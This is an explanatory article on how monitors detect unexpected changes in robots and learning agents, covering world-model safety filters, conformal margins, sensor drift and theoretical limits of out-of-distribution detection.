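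Independent sensors are the most direct remedy, as with the Mars rovers that compare wheel counts with camera measurements. A physical law can also provide an expectation that doesn't come from training data. A robot arm's momentum changes only when forces act on it, so software can use the arm's mass and motor forces to calculate how it should move, and attribute any other change to an outside force, such as a collision. This check, called a momentum observer, still depends on the joint sensors and needs the weight of whatever the arm is carrying. It also can't detect that the arm has picked up the wrong cup if that cup weighs the same as the right one.

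### Changes where the agent never goes

An agent can't observe a change in a place it avoids. In the 2006 grid world, a learner that had found a penalty in one corner stayed away from it, so it could easily miss the penalty's change into a reward. Anderson and colleagues calculated how likely the learner was to discover such a change. It made a random move on 5% of steps and had four moves to choose from, so when it stood next to the corner, its chance of stepping in was

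0.05 × 1/4 = 1.25% per step

The learner was also seldom next to the corner. After each reward, it restarted in one of 62 squares, only two of which were next to the corner, so only about one restart in 2,480 would lead directly into it. If the learner collected the other reward every seven steps, the best possible average, it would take about 17,000 steps to discover the change. This estimate ignores the small chance of wandering towards the corner from farther away. The experiment lasted only 10,000 steps after each change, and the simple monitor needed three surprises before it responded.

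In this example the agent only misses an opportunity, but the same mechanism can hide a danger. An agent rarely uses its fallback, so a backup radio could fail and go unnoticed for months until someone needs it.

The remedy is probing, which means acting to test an expectation. If the learner made random moves 80% of the time, its chance of stepping into the corner from the next square would rise to 20%, but it would lose some reward. A targeted probe usually sacrifices less. An operator can switch on the backup radio once a month, and a robot can push an object gently to learn how it responds to force. Probing is a poor choice when the test could cause serious harm.

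### A world model outside its training range

A world model can fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the policy it is supposed to check. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car must avoid two hazards. The training data never showed the car inside one of them. When the world model simulated driving into that hazard, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe position elsewhere. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that an inaccurate forecast can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

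Seo and colleagues' system, UNISafe, has several networks make the same prediction and treats strong disagreement among them as a danger. Cao and Bansal found that this method can miss dangers or intervene too often. On the slippery patch, the networks had all learned from runs at normal speed and made similar wrong predictions, so their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the crash. In another simulation, where a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, the networks disagreed so often that the safety controller kept taking over and the robot stalled. UNISafe had the fewest safety failures when conditions changed, but it often left the task unfinished.

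The difference between the predicted and observed states was a better signal on the slippery patch, where it rose as soon as the car entered. Cao and Bansal built a safety filter around this difference:

1. The filter measures how far the observed state is from the predicted one.
2. It uses recent errors to draw a margin around the next prediction.
3. It searches within that margin for the most dangerous state.
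4. If that state is too dangerous, a safety controller takes over.

The filter was tested on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The arm replayed recorded movements, and the filter could intervene. When the camera images were delayed, the filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best alternative.

However, the observed state is not fully independent of the prediction. The network infers it from both the camera image and the prediction, so a wrong prediction could influence the observed state and hide part of the error.

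### Random noise

Some outcomes are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong. In the dustpan test, the prediction error jumped when the tomato bounced chaotically during the arm's grasp of the dustpan. Setting the threshold high enough to avoid a false alarm here could also make the monitor miss a real failure.

UNISafe tries to separate noise from ignorance with the following score:

disagreement = entropy of the combined forecast − average entropy of the separate forecasts

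Entropy measures how spread out a forecast is. As a simplified example, suppose two networks predict whether the tomato will bounce left or right. If both give even odds, the combined forecast also gives even odds and the disagreement is zero. If one predicts left with certainty and the other predicts right with certainty, the combined forecast is the same, but the disagreement is at its maximum. In the first case the networks have learned that the bounce is random, while in the second at least one of them is wrong.

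This score is available before the bounce, but it misses mistakes that the networks share. The prediction error can reveal those mistakes afterwards, but it does not show whether noise or ignorance caused the error. A monitor can combine the two by dividing the error by the networks' predicted spread, much as a conformal band allows for the normal spread of scores. But if the networks predicted too much noise, the monitor would miss real failures.

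### Slow drift

Designers often let a monitor update its expectations so that it stops raising alarms about harmless changes, but such a monitor can miss gradual damage. Suppose wear makes a vehicle travel 0.1% less far each day for the same motor effort, and the monitor allows a 2% difference from the previous day. It will never raise an alarm, although after 100 days the vehicle covers 9.5% less distance. A monitor that kept the original distance as its reference would raise an alarm on day 21. It would also raise false alarms after harmless lasting changes, such as a move to softer ground, until someone reset the reference.

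Cao and Bansal set their safety margin with adaptive conformal inference, a version of conformal prediction that keeps adjusting its limit. In their tests, they set a target of 20% for the share of steps on which errors exceed the limit. Without a cap on the limit, the actual share after T steps differs from 20% by at most 17/T for any sequence of errors, which is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps. A monitor that counted how often errors exceeded the limit would therefore eventually give about the same reading for a healthy robot and a worn one.

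Their filter avoids this problem because it responds to the size of the limit. Larger errors widen the margin and make the robot more cautious. They use earlier calibration runs to cap the margin so that the search stays close to realistic states. Once drift has pushed the margin to the cap, further errors no longer make the robot more cautious.

### Harm before the evidence

Sometimes the first clear mismatch appears only after damage has become unavoidable. In the vase simulation, a filter that relied on the world model without correcting for the model's errors intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover.

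One response is to judge an action before the robot carries it out. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on images from successful and failed runs. A second network predicts how the detector would represent the scene after a proposed action, and uses this prediction to estimate the risk of failure. Any warning therefore depends on the accuracy of the prediction. Like Foresight, *ReAP* may also miss new kinds of failure.

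Early alarms are also harder to evaluate. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) compares two monitors on simulated tasks. The monitor that gave earlier alarms on two groups of tasks raised 29% to 38% of its alarms before the failure began, compared with 7% to 21% for the other. Some of these early alarms may have been useful warnings, and others may have been false alarms in runs that later failed for an unrelated reason. Gao and colleagues point out that an alarm isn't false just because an intervention prevented the failure. Researchers therefore need independent evidence of when trouble started.

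### Monitoring the monitor

A second monitor can check the conditions the first depends on, such as whether sensor data are recent, the model's errors remain small and a safe command is still available. These checks can be much simpler than the monitor they protect. For example, in the dustpan test with delayed images, the delay was ten frames, or about two-thirds of a second. A reliable time stamp would have revealed it without a world model.

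The second monitor can fail too, but engineers don't need an endless series of monitors if the last one is simple enough to test thoroughly. One option is a timer that checks for a regular signal from the main monitor. It can show that the monitor has stopped, but not that its judgements are correct. Gao and colleagues note that even small prediction errors do not prove that a model is valid. These checks also offer little protection against an attacker who knows the alarm threshold and can stay within it.

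### Why no monitor can detect every change

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no detector works against every possible change. They consider detectors that judge one observation at a time. The argument has four steps:

1. The detector reduces each observation to a score and raises an alarm for certain scores.
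2. Several different observations can have the same score.
3. New conditions could make some of these observations more common and others rarer, without changing how often each score occurs.
4. The detector would then raise alarms exactly as often as in normal conditions, which is no better than chance.

Suppose a delivery robot normally visits four doors equally often, and its monitor scores each visit by that door's normal probability, which is 25%. If a fault sends the robot to the third door every time, every visit still scores 25%, so the monitor cannot detect the change. The same argument applies to expectation monitors if the situation, the action and the result together count as one observation.

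A monitor that looked at many visits together would detect this fault, because the robot would never reach the other three doors. But if it only counted visits to each door, it would miss a fault that made the robot visit the doors in a fixed rotation. More data do not remove the problem entirely. *New Tests of Uniformity on the Compact Classical Groups* (2016) cites a classical result that any general test of whether data fit a distribution is weak against small departures from it, except in a limited number of directions.

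Zhang and colleagues also prove that no detector can be perfect if normal and new conditions can produce the same observation. For example, a stationary robot may be waiting its turn or may have broken down.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 work, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that a detector cannot learn to recognise new conditions from examples of normal ones alone if the new conditions can be anything. When an observation can occur in both normal and new conditions, the best way to classify it depends on how common the new conditions are, which normal data do not show. Learning can fail even when the two never overlap, because a finite set of normal examples does not show exactly where normal conditions end. This second result covers standard neural networks when the number of possible inputs is unlimited.

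### Assumptions that make detection possible

These proofs do not rule out detectors that work under narrower assumptions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) identify several sufficient assumptions in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*.

| Assumption | Can a detector learn from normal data alone? |
|---|---|
| Normal and new observations do not overlap | Not in general |
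| A known minimum gap separates them | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and the probability density of one group varies smoothly | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and normal observations form a convex region (one without holes or dents) | Not in general |
| As in the previous row, and normal observations have a probability density | Yes |

"Yes" means that enough data can make the detector's errors as small as the designer likes, but it may be impossible to know in advance how much is enough. With a gap or smooth densities, the designer can calculate a sufficient amount if the normal region has a known maximum size.

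The easiest assumption to apply is that a gap separates normal readings from faulty ones. Suppose a vehicle normally advances between 90 and 110 cm per step, and every fault produces a distance more than 10 cm outside that range. Any reading within 10 cm of a past normal reading must then be normal, so the monitor can accept it. With past readings of 95 and 105 cm, the monitor accepts everything from 85 to 115 cm, which covers the whole normal range and no faults. If a motor fault makes the vehicle advance 112 cm per step, the assumption is false and the monitor misses the fault.

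Engineers can rarely verify such assumptions for camera images. Fang and colleagues advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere, and Zhang and colleagues argue that designers must specify which changes matter. One way to do this is to monitor performance, as Anderson and colleagues advise, because that counts only changes that affect the task.

The delivery robot could expect a receipt from each addressee. Missing receipts would reveal that it was visiting the wrong doors, whatever the cause, and the monitor would ignore a harmless change in the order of visits. The monitor would still miss broken contents in a parcel, because a receipt shows only that someone received the parcel.
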